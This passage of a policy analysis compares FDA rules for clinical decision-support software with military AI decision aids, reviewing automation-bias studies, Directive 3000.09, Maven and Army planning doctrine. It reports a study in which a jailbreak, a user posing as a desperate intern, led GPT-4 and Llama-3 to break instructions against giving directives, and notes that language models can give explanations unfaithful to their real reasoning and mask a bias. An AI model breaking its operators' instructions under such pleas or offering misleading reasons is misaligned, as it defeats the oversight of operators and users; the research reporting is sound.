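Rosbach's group also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In their final estimates, the experts gave their own earlier judgment a weight of 0.55 and the model's a weight of 0.44. With a ten-second countdown, the model's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Time pressure did not make the experts cross the threshold more often, but when they did, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. This is better evidence for the claim about urgency that the FDA kept in 2026 than the paper the agency cites.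 The experiment did not include a list, and it isn't obvious what a list would look like when the answer is a percentage. A range might be the closest equivalent.

### When is more checking worth it?

The FDA's theory assumes that a list makes people check more. Even if it does, more checking doesn't always produce better decisions, because people who check good advice sometimes reject it. A simple model with invented numbers shows how the benefit of catching bad advice trades off against the harm of rejecting good advice.

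Let p be the share of cases in which the aid is right, and let a be the share in which the user accepts its advice without checking. When users do check, they reach the right answer in a share r of the cases where the aid was right, and in a share w of the cases where it was wrong. Total accuracy is then:

p[a + (1 − a)r] + (1 − p)(1 − a)w

The first part covers good advice, which users either accept or check. The second covers bad advice, where only users who check can be right. Checking another case gains (1 − p)w on average, from catching bad advice, and loses p(1 − r), from rejecting good advice. It therefore improves accuracy only if:

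p < w / (w + 1 − r)

Suppose that users who check are right 95% of the time when the aid is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. More checking then improves their decisions only if the aid is right less than about 92.3% of the time. Suppose also that people accept a single recommendation unchecked in 60% of cases and the top entry of a list unchecked in 30%. The table shows the result for 1,000 cases.

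| Aid's accuracy | Display | Errors when the aid is wrong | Errors when the aid is right | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Single recommendation | 76 | 18 | 90.6% |
| 90% | List | 58 | 31.5 | 91.1% |
| 95% | Single recommendation | 38 | 19 | 94.3% |
| 95% | List | 29 | 33.3 | 93.8% |

The list reduces the harm from bad advice in both cases. But with the more accurate aid, it causes more mistakes than it prevents, so a regulator who counted only commission errors would consider the list a success even though overall accuracy fell.

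Errors also differ in how much harm they do. With the aid that is right 95% of the time, the list prevents 9 errors of following bad advice and adds about 14 of rejecting good advice. It would still be worth having if following bad advice did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. That could be true of a weapon, if the bad advice is to fire and rejecting good advice means waiting.

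In the model, people check good and bad advice equally often. A display that made them check mainly when the aid was wrong would improve accuracy. Suppose that, with the aid that is right 95% of the time, people still accepted 60% of its good advice unchecked but only 30% of its bad advice. Accuracy would rise to 95.2%, higher than with either display in the table. Lists that grow when the program's confidence is low are meant to do this, but they can work only if low confidence is a good predictor of mistakes.

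A list can also help people check advice by showing them the right answer. If it raised the success rate on bad advice from 60% to more than 75%, it would do better than the single recommendation even with the more accurate aid. A list of four antibiotics might well do that when the top one is unsuitable and one of the other three is better.

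## Can users independently review the basis of a recommendation?

A doctor who sees four antibiotics needs some idea of why the software picked those four. Criterion 4 therefore requires that users be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation. It is separate from Criterion 3, which excludes directives, and software that offers a list of options can still fail Criterion 4.

Criterion 4 has mattered more since January 2026 because the FDA's new leniency towards single recommendations applies only to software that meets this criterion. A program that names the one appropriate drug without showing the basis for that recommendation is still a regulated device.

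### What the FDA recommends disclosing

The FDA recommends that developers tell users four things:

- the software's purpose, including which professionals should use it and for which patients
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be
- how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies
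- what is known and unknown about the individual patient, such as missing or corrupted values

The developer of the antibiotic program might explain that it is for hospital doctors treating adults with pneumonia, that it uses the patient's allergies, kidney tests and recent prescriptions, and that it follows a particular edition of a guideline. Next to the four drugs, the screen might show a warning that the patient's last kidney test is eight months old. That warning could be the most useful item, because the safe dose of many antibiotics depends on how well the kidneys clear them from the body.

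General information can go in the labeling, but the FDA wants patient-specific details in the output itself. It asks for plain language, even when the algorithm is complex or proprietary. It also tells developers to put the most relevant information first to avoid information overload. Developers may take another approach if it enables independent review, and some may need usability testing to find out whether their approach does.

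### Two lists that fail

One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that uses a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, to list follow-up options for a doctor to consider in a non-urgent decision. The developer trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and provides a summary of its performance. But the doctor can't tell which information the software takes from the record, or which variables influenced its recommendations. The doctor also can't find out whether the developer kept the test data separate from the training data, or how the cases varied in breast density and ethnicity, so it is hard to judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

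Another example is software that ranks treatments for depression using the outcomes of clinical studies. The FDA classes it as a device, even though it shows the doctor what patient information it uses and the decision is again not urgent. The agency does not apply that label to very similar software that ranks chemotherapy drugs, and the main difference is what each program shows the doctor.

| What the doctor can see | Chemotherapy list | Depression list | Mammography list |
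|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patient information used | Yes | Yes | Not adequately |
| Evidence behind the list | Full study reports, with a summary of each study's strength | No full reports | Size of the training data and summary results |
| Reasons for this patient's list | Closest-matching studies and drug warnings | Neither | No key variables |
| Criterion 4 | Passes | Fails | Fails |

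This is a demanding standard. The FDA faults the depression software for leaving out the full trial reports, though a psychiatrist might be satisfied with a good summary of each trial. In all three examples the FDA also assumes that the doctor has "sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. Reading one trial report carefully can take longer than an appointment, so most doctors probably won't read them all.

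### Too urgent to review

The FDA gives the example of software that analyses patient information and sounds an alarm when it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can quickly cause organ failure. The software fails Criterion 3 because it gives a specific diagnostic output. It also fails Criterion 4 because the decision is time-critical, so the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alarm.

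A better explanation wouldn't solve this problem, because the doctor would have no time to read it. Offering more options wouldn't solve it either. Software that listed four antibiotics for a patient with sepsis would presumably pass Criterion 3 but still fail Criterion 4.

The rule is sensible. It leaves doctors to check a recommendation themselves when they have time. Otherwise, somebody should have checked the software beforehand, and device regulation gives the FDA that job. Because the FDA's check happens before the software is used, it doesn't delay the alarm at the bedside.

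Urgency is only a rough guide to whether a doctor can review a recommendation, because some checks are much quicker than others. A nurse can confirm a fever and low blood pressure in a couple of minutes, while a week might not be enough to assess a database of cancer trials. FDA officials allow for this difference, but none of the agency's examples includes an estimate of how long a check would take.

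Research doesn't clearly support the FDA's claim that urgency increases automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues describe conflicting findings from earlier studies and suggest that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. The FDA can justify its treatment of urgent software without that claim, though, because even a doctor with no automation bias needs time to check a recommendation.

### Available, understandable and examined

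Suppose the antibiotic program cites a clinical trial. The information is available if the doctor can open the report, and understandable if someone with the doctor's training could follow it. But the doctor examines it only by opening the report and considering whether the trial's patients resemble their own patient.

Criterion 4 requires that the basis of a recommendation be available to the software's intended users and that they be able to understand it, because software can't enable a review if its users can't make sense of what it shows. The FDA's requests for plain language and usability testing follow from this. The criterion doesn't require users to actually examine the basis, because it concerns only what the software is intended to enable.

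The FDA also considers urgency and the level of automation, both of which affect how users are likely to behave. But it doesn't recommend that developers measure how often users open the evidence or catch the software's mistakes. It leaves researchers to test whether disclosure leads to better decisions, and their results are mixed.

### Do explanations help doctors reject wrong advice?

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read about patients with breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary AI model and three from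 a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the participants also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm done by the biased model. Their estimated benefit was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a little but probably didn't undo most of the harm.

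One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as older patients' low bone density. Jabbour said the problem was that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a prediction but not why, so the experiment is stronger evidence against heatmaps than against the plain-language explanations that the FDA recommends. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, but adding a visual explanation raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain.

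Written explanations have done better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked without AI, and the others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, in one of three formats. The table's last column gives a range where the rate depended on whether the model's explanation was also wrong.

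| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice the model's errors. The comparison with the ranked list supports this, but the comparison with a bare diagnosis does not, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with or without the reasoning. Some of the improvement probably came from GPT-4 itself, which was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after one statistical adjustment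 for this difference, but disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format.

Radiologists accepted a wrong top answer most often when it came in a ranked list with reasons attached, which is awkward for the FDA because it prefers that format. Spitzer's group suggests that a list of five diagnoses may discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because GPT-4 was wrong about only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and these were not always the same cases.

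In all these experiments, participants could ignore the explanation. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, required participants to evaluate it. They gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin disease. After answering alone, the physicians saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited. They had to rate whether each passage supported the model's answer before they could change their own.

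The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the system was useful overall. But in 48 decisions, a physician started with the right answer and the model offered a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the passages supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing that the answer is correct. The physicians had looked at the evidence, as the FDA would want, and some of them misjudged it. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control the quality of the citations. Some physicians may have been persuaded by the answer first and then found support for it in the passages, but even then, having to look at the evidence wasn't enough to protect them from a wrong answer.

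### The effort of checking

Hospitals often buy decision aids to save time, and checking the recommendations uses some of that time. If a doctor writes 20 prescriptions a day and needs five minutes to read the sources behind each recommendation, full review takes an hour and 40 minutes a day. Most doctors would skip much of the reading or stop using the program. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are more likely to defer to AI when its output is harder to verify.

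Even a little extra work can make people less likely to reject an AI's answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Half only had to mark each figure as right or wrong. The other half also had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This second group accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so its overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66%). The effect was weak, but hospital software can create the same incentive if accepting the recommended drug takes one click and choosing another means filling in a form.

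The kind of mistake mattered much more. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the reporting rules. Those rules were at the bottom of every screen, but many people evidently didn't read them or couldn't apply them.

Professionals may check AI advice more carefully than online workers do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that three studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of automation bias, and four other studies of experts found none. People paid to finish tasks quickly have little reason to review the advice properly, so experiments on them may exaggerate automation bias.

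Experts can still be misled by wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. All of them could see the mammograms and were trained to read them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the percentages may not carry over to real hospitals.

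### When the stated reasons aren't the real ones

A program that follows a guideline can show the rule it applied, such as "penicillin allergy, so no amoxicillin". A language model generates its reasons the same way it generates its answer, and nothing guarantees that those reasons produced the answer. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge research showing that such explanations can be unfaithful to the model's decision. Chanda and colleagues explain that an answer likewise may not reflect the sources the system retrieved, even when it cites them.

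Whether a doctor can independently review a recommendation depends on what its "basis" is. If the basis is the medical evidence, the doctor can check whether the cited guideline supports the drug for this patient, and how the model reached its answer matters less. If the basis is the process that produced the answer, the doctor can't review it by reading the model's own account. The FDA asks for both the sources and an account of how the logic was applied to the patient.

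The evidence alone may be enough to check one prescription, but how the software reached its recommendation matters for detecting a bias that affects many patients. The heatmaps for the biased pneumonia model gave a clue to the bias by highlighting the patients' bones, whereas a language model with the same bias could hide it by writing a convincing paragraph about their lungs.

Readers don't always notice faulty reasoning either. In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 94.0% when it contained mistakes. Some had probably recognised the right diagnosis themselves, in which case the bad reasoning did no harm. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises work by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations from language models made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though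 the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

### Can a language model stay within the exemption?

A language model can also give a kind of advice its developer never intended. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) told GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 to act as decision support for a doctor's office, without FDA authorisation. They told the models not to give specific directives, especially in time-critical situations. In another version of the test, they also supplied 48 examples from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

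The researchers asked each model about preventive care and then about an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest or a stroke. Finally, they tried a jailbreak, a message designed to make a model break its instructions. In it, the user claimed to be an intern who didn't know what to do. They covered five medical specialties and ran each set of requests five times. The table shows how often the models gave the kind of advice that would make software a device.

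| Request | GPT-4, instructions only | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, instructions only | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Plea from the "intern" | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The zeros for preventive care count only final answers. Llama-3 began to give a directive in four of its 25 responses under the shorter instructions, then replaced the text with a refusal.

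All the advice was clinically appropriate, such as calling emergency services or giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. A model that followed its instructions would have been less helpful to someone trying to help a dying patient, so the result shows a problem with the rule as well as with the models.

Both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well current ones follow instructions. Weissman and colleagues tested only whether the models avoided directives, especially urgent ones. They didn't ask the models to show the basis for their advice or test whether a doctor could have reviewed it. The FDA's 2026 leniency might cover some single answers to non-urgent questions, but software intended to give the emergency advice would still fail Criterion 4.

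The FDA's approach works best for software with a narrow purpose, such as a program that only ranks antibiotics, because the developer can say in advance whether users will have time to check its recommendations. That is harder to predict for a general-purpose model, which may get questions about both vaccinations and a cardiac arrest.

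## What rules govern military decision aids now?

No outside regulator checks military decision aids before armed forces buy them. In the United States, the Department of Defense writes most of the rules for its own software, within limits set by the law of war and Congress. Its main policy on automation in weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive binds the whole department, but the department can rewrite it.

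### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive covers autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further help from an operator once activated, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops use them, but semi-autonomous weapons don't.

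The Pentagon also exempts some autonomous weapons from its most senior review, including those that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks while an operator supervises. A Patriot battery that fires unless its crew vetoes the shot appears to fit this exception. These weapons must still pass the ordinary tests, but the exemption covers some of the military's most urgent decisions. The FDA, by contrast, treats urgency as a reason to check software before anyone uses it, because the user won't have time to.

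Designers of both kinds of weapon must let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has never had a clear definition. An officer who studies each target for an hour and one who approves a whole list in a minute could both claim to meet it.

The requirements for the display are more concrete. It must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. It must also provide clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the system's technology and data sources. This requirement is the closest to the FDA's, which is that doctors can review the basis for a recommendation.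 But an operator could understand the system in general without knowing why it picked out a particular lorry.

The directive sets no minimum number of options and doesn't mention automation bias, although its list of possible causes of failure includes "faulty human-machine interaction".

It relies more on testing and training. The armed services must test weapons in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt, and retest them after significant changes. They must also certify that operators have learned what the system can do and how to exercise judgment over it. The training requirement probably matters as much as the display. Kahn and colleagues compared how the Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis, a ship-based air-defence system, and concluded that an organisation's training and procedures can themselves create automation bias.

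### Does the directive leave out decision aids?

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think policymakers have neglected this software because they assume it leaves human judgment intact.

The directive's text mostly supports their reading. It excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a program that compares three ways of crossing a river is not a weapon in any ordinary sense.

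It is harder to say whether the directive covers targeting software. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that use automation to identify potential targets, draw an operator's attention to them, or prioritize targets the operator has selected. The directive therefore applies when the computer in an air-defence battery ranks incoming missiles for its crew, but it may not apply when a program at a headquarters produces a similar ranking and an officer sends the coordinates to an aircraft.

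The answer depends on whether the headquarters program is part of a weapon system. The directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary, which defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, personnel and services they need to be self-sufficient. The argument that targeting software is related equipment is rather weak, because an aircraft can drop a bomb without it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways are probably right about stand-alone software, but their claim doesn't hold for target ranking built into a weapon.

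Some analysts would close the gap by changing the definition of a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that a software-run kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, should itself count as one.

The Pentagon does not seem to have answered the memo directly. The closest it came to a reply was a general statement that a defense official gave to a news outlet in June 2026, reported in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully.

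This doesn't answer the memo's objection. Rosen and Anderson-Samways accept that a person formally authorises each use of force, but they worry that the software has already shaped the decision by then. The official also described the directive as stricter than it is, saying that the department maintains in it that a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive permits weapons that, once someone has activated them, choose and attack targets without further human input.

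### A late revision and two defense bills

The directive may already be out of date. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

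The update was still pending on July 24, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared. The 90 days ended on September 3, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. If it hasn't, the 2023 text still applies.

Congress has meanwhile required the Pentagon to set up a team from across the department to oversee the assessment of AI models. The requirement is in Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defense policy law. The team was due by June 2026 and has until June 2027 to produce a standard framework for assessing models.

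Section 1533 concerns models rather than weapons, so it can cover a planning program that the directive doesn't. But it doesn't regulate how a program displays its results. A model that ranks targets accurately in a test could do well under such a framework even if officers later accept its mistakes without checking. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to fund more testing before the framework is ready, because troops are already using these systems.

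The House bill for fiscal year 2027 addresses the directive's gap more directly. According to the summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, section 1513 would make the Pentagon revise the directive to cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes fuller wording that names operational planning, target development, recommendations to attack, and weaponeering (choosing the type and number of munitions for a target). Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change", which also suggests that the present directive doesn't cover such software.

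Section 1513 would cover both single plans and lists of plans, because a list of four can influence a decision as much as one plan can. It would require rules on approval, testing, human involvement and auditing, but leave most of the details to the Pentagon. Another part of the bill would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The program could eventually provide the kind of evidence Senator Cassidy asked the FDA for, if officers recognise a bad recommendation as an AI incident and report it.

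The Senate Armed Services Committee's version is more detailed. Liang reports that it would require ways for operators to supervise and stop a system, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. NOTUS reports that it would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the bill doesn't specify what that judgment would involve.

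Another Senate bill, S. 4682, comes closer to independent review. The text on GovInfo would require a weapon system to give operators enough information about its "decision logic" to understand and oversee it. It would also require records good enough to check, after an attack, whether the system and its operators had followed the rules. Such records can help investigators find a recurring fault, but they can't protect the people hit in the first strike.

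None of these provisions had become law by mid-October. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). A Senate attempt to take up its own bill failed that month, despite a vote of 50 to 46 in favour (LegiScan, 2026, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). On October 15, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the full House's bill with the Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

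### Britain, the European Union and the Red Cross

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies to AI across the department, so it covers a planning tool even if the tool isn't part of a weapon. Project teams must assess the ethical risks of their systems, and the riskiest projects need approval at the most senior levels. The ministry's wider principles require people to understand AI systems well enough for their role and to remain responsible for what those systems do. Like the American directive, JSP 936 does not require a program to offer more than one option.

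The most explicit rule on automation bias is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many medical devices. Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, particularly when it provides information or recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard it and stop the system.

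This requirement applies to both single recommendations and lists. It is fairly mild, since people can know about automation bias and still show it, as Skitka's students did after learning about it in training.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it.

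The EU AI Act's protections do not extend to the target of an air strike, because Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company develops them. If a company sells the same program to an army and to a civilian ambulance service, the Act can cover the ambulance service's use but not the army's.

The law of war applies whatever software an army uses. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are not civilians or civilian objects. Britain has ratified the protocol, and the United States hasn't but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. An officer who approves a target because it came first on a list may therefore have broken the law if a further check was feasible, which depends partly on how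 much time the officer had.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has argued in reports and in a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General that decision aids should support the people who make these legal judgments without replacing them. It focuses on what the person understands and decides, and it doesn't treat a list of options as sufficient protection.

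| Rule | Is it binding? | Does it cover stand-alone military aids? | What does it require of the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Within the Pentagon | Probably not | A clear display; no minimum number of options |
| Section 1533 | On the Pentagon | Yes, if they use AI models | Nothing specific |
| House section 1513 | Not unless enacted | Yes, if they use AI | Left mostly to the Pentagon |
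| JSP 936 | Within the Ministry of Defence | Yes, if they use AI | No minimum number of options |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, though its high-risk duties don't apply yet | No | People must be able to interpret and override it |
| ICRC recommendations | No | Yes | It should support human judgment |

### What officers see on the screen

The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 by using AI to find objects in drone video. The current system combines satellite images, sensor data and other intelligence on one map. In 2024, Bloomberg described a version that put yellow boxes around potential targets and blue ones around friendly forces and places the military must not strike.

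Maven can also rank targets. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Maven had suggested hundreds of targets for the American campaign in Iran, given their coordinates, and ranked them by importance. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that Maven reportedly includes Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of that war, an average of one every 86 seconds. Each attack may have had more than 86 seconds of thought, because many people work at the same time and planners may have chosen some targets long before. But the average suggests how quickly an approval process would have to move if it examined every target afresh.

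Early in the war the United States also struck a girls' school that its records had labelled a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. It isn't clear from NOTUS's account whether AI selected the school. The error is still relevant to any targeting program that uses such records, because listing more targets wouldn't have corrected the school's label.

Other software proposes courses of action. In a 2023 demonstration of Palantir's AI platform, an operator asked for three ways to attack an enemy vehicle, and the program proposed an aircraft, long-range artillery and a ground team. The operator could then send these options to a commander. The demonstration was marketing, so it shows what Palantir thought a military customer would want, not how well the program worked.

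Researchers at the US Army's research laboratory built a more ambitious program, COA-GPT, and described it in 2024. A commander enters the mission in words and images, and a language model drafts a plan within seconds. The commander can then ask for changes in ordinary language. The researchers tested it in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II, which differs greatly from a real battlefield. COA-GPT is relevant here mainly because its user can get an alternative by objecting to the first plan, even if the screen never shows several plans at once.

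Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners who once asked AI only how to hit a chosen target now also ask it which targets to attack, what to attack them with, and how to organise the strikes. Clark argued that specialists on a human planning team can catch each other's mistakes, while it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a hypothetical example of how these outputs could fit together. An analyst first sees a ranked target list with the sources for each entry, the system's confidence, and an estimate of harm to civilians. After choosing a target, the analyst asks for several ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the system offers one revised plan using aircraft already in the area, warning that their bomb has a larger blast. The same system therefore gives a single recommendation only when there isn't time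 to compare a list of options.

### Thousands of options in an hour

In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during combat. The series of trials was called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force reported that in the second trial, software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams working without it. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

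That is roughly 300 solutions to each problem. At ten seconds each, a battle manager would need 50 minutes to review the solutions to one problem. In practice the software has to select or rank them, so most of the extra options will never reach a person.

The third trial also measured quality. The Air Force reported that the software was up to 90% faster than traditional methods, and that 97% of the best tool's solutions were viable and tactically valid. People working without AI took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options met that standard. The comparison favors the software, because it sets the best of several tools against human teams in general. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force was more cautious about the trials in September 2025, saying that the AI produced more plans and produced them faster, but that they weren't necessarily all viable.

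These figures measure the quality of the options, not how people used them. An officer who accepted every suggestion from a tool that was right 97% of the time would do much better than the human teams did, but would also carry out the 3% that were wrong. The published figures don't show how often battle managers caught a bad suggestion.

### The Army already asks for several plans

US Army staffs were preparing lists of options long before software could do it for them. FM 5-0, the Army's field manual on planning, sets out a seven-step process in which the staff studies the mission, develops courses of action, tests each one in a war game, and compares them before the commander decides. Each course of action has to pass five screening criteria:

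- **Feasible:** the unit can carry it out with the time, space and resources available.
- **Acceptable:** the likely gains justify the cost and risk.
- **Suitable:** it accomplishes the mission and fits the commander's intent and guidance.
- **Distinguishable:** it differs significantly from the other courses of action, for example in how the force moves or how it uses its reserve.
- **Complete:** it covers the whole mission, including the main tasks, the supporting tasks and the conditions the force should achieve by the end.

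The fourth criterion, that plans be distinguishable, addresses a problem the FDA's rule leaves open. A company can satisfy the FDA by listing four very similar drugs, or one good drug and three poor ones. An Army staff can't count the same attack on the northern bridge at 5:00 and at 5:30 as two different plans, and a hopeless plan should fail one of the other criteria. Officers still complain about "throwaway" courses of action that staffs include to make their favourite look better, so the criteria evidently don't always prevent artificial choices.

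After comparing the plans, the staff normally recommends one, and the commander can accept it, change it, choose another or reject them all. The commander therefore gets a single recommendation along with the alternatives and the staff's reasons for rejecting them.

The manual is authoritative, but officers apply it with judgment. It allows a commander who is short of time to limit the number of courses of action or tell the staff to develop only one. A commander who asks for only one decides to do without alternatives before the planning starts, and knows that nobody has examined them.

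## How would the FDA test sort military decision aids?

Nobody appears to have proposed applying the FDA's test to military software, so any military version is hypothetical. The closest proposal is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which asks Congress for two rules, neither of which depends on how many options the software shows. The first would require an AI system to meet standards for robustness, human oversight and explainability before the Pentagon awarded a contract for it. The second would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacked, although commanders could waive this and urgent defensive systems would be exempt.

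In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that criticisms of one type of military AI don't always apply to another, and that regulators should therefore deal with particular systems and uses. A rule borrowed from medicine could likewise work well for planning software and badly for air defence, so it makes sense to try it on separate cases.

### A military version of the four criteria

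The rule would need two levels of scrutiny. The first, ordinary procurement, is the contracting and testing that armed forces already apply to software they buy. The second, heightened review, would be a separate approval before troops could use the software, based on evidence of how well it works when its intended users operate it. As in medicine, the rule would not ban any product.

| FDA criterion | Military equivalent for ordinary procurement |
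|---|---|
| 1. Does not analyse images or signals | Works from reports, not raw sensor data such as drone video or radar |
| 2. Uses medical information | Uses information from well-understood and accepted sources |
| 3. Supports or provides recommendations | Offers options and is not intended to direct the user's choice |
| 4. Enables independent review | Shows the basis for its options to a user who has time to check it |

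A military rule could apply all four FDA criteria or only Criteria 3 and 4. Under the shorter version, software would face heightened review if it gave a single directive, did not show the reasons for its output, or was used for urgent decisions.

Criterion 4 can be applied to military decision aids fairly easily. The FDA wants doctors to be able to tell whether the data behind a program represent patients like their own, and an officer would need to know whether the data represent similar terrain. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example that a model trained on overhead images of Houston would not perform well on images of Germany or Russia. An officer in Germany could hardly judge that model's suggestions without knowing where its training images came from.

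Four cases show how the two rules would work.

| Decision aid | Short rule | Full rule | Does the result match the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three courses of action for a planned operation | Ordinary procurement | Ordinary procurement, if it works from reports | Partly; it ignores how much harm a bad plan could do |
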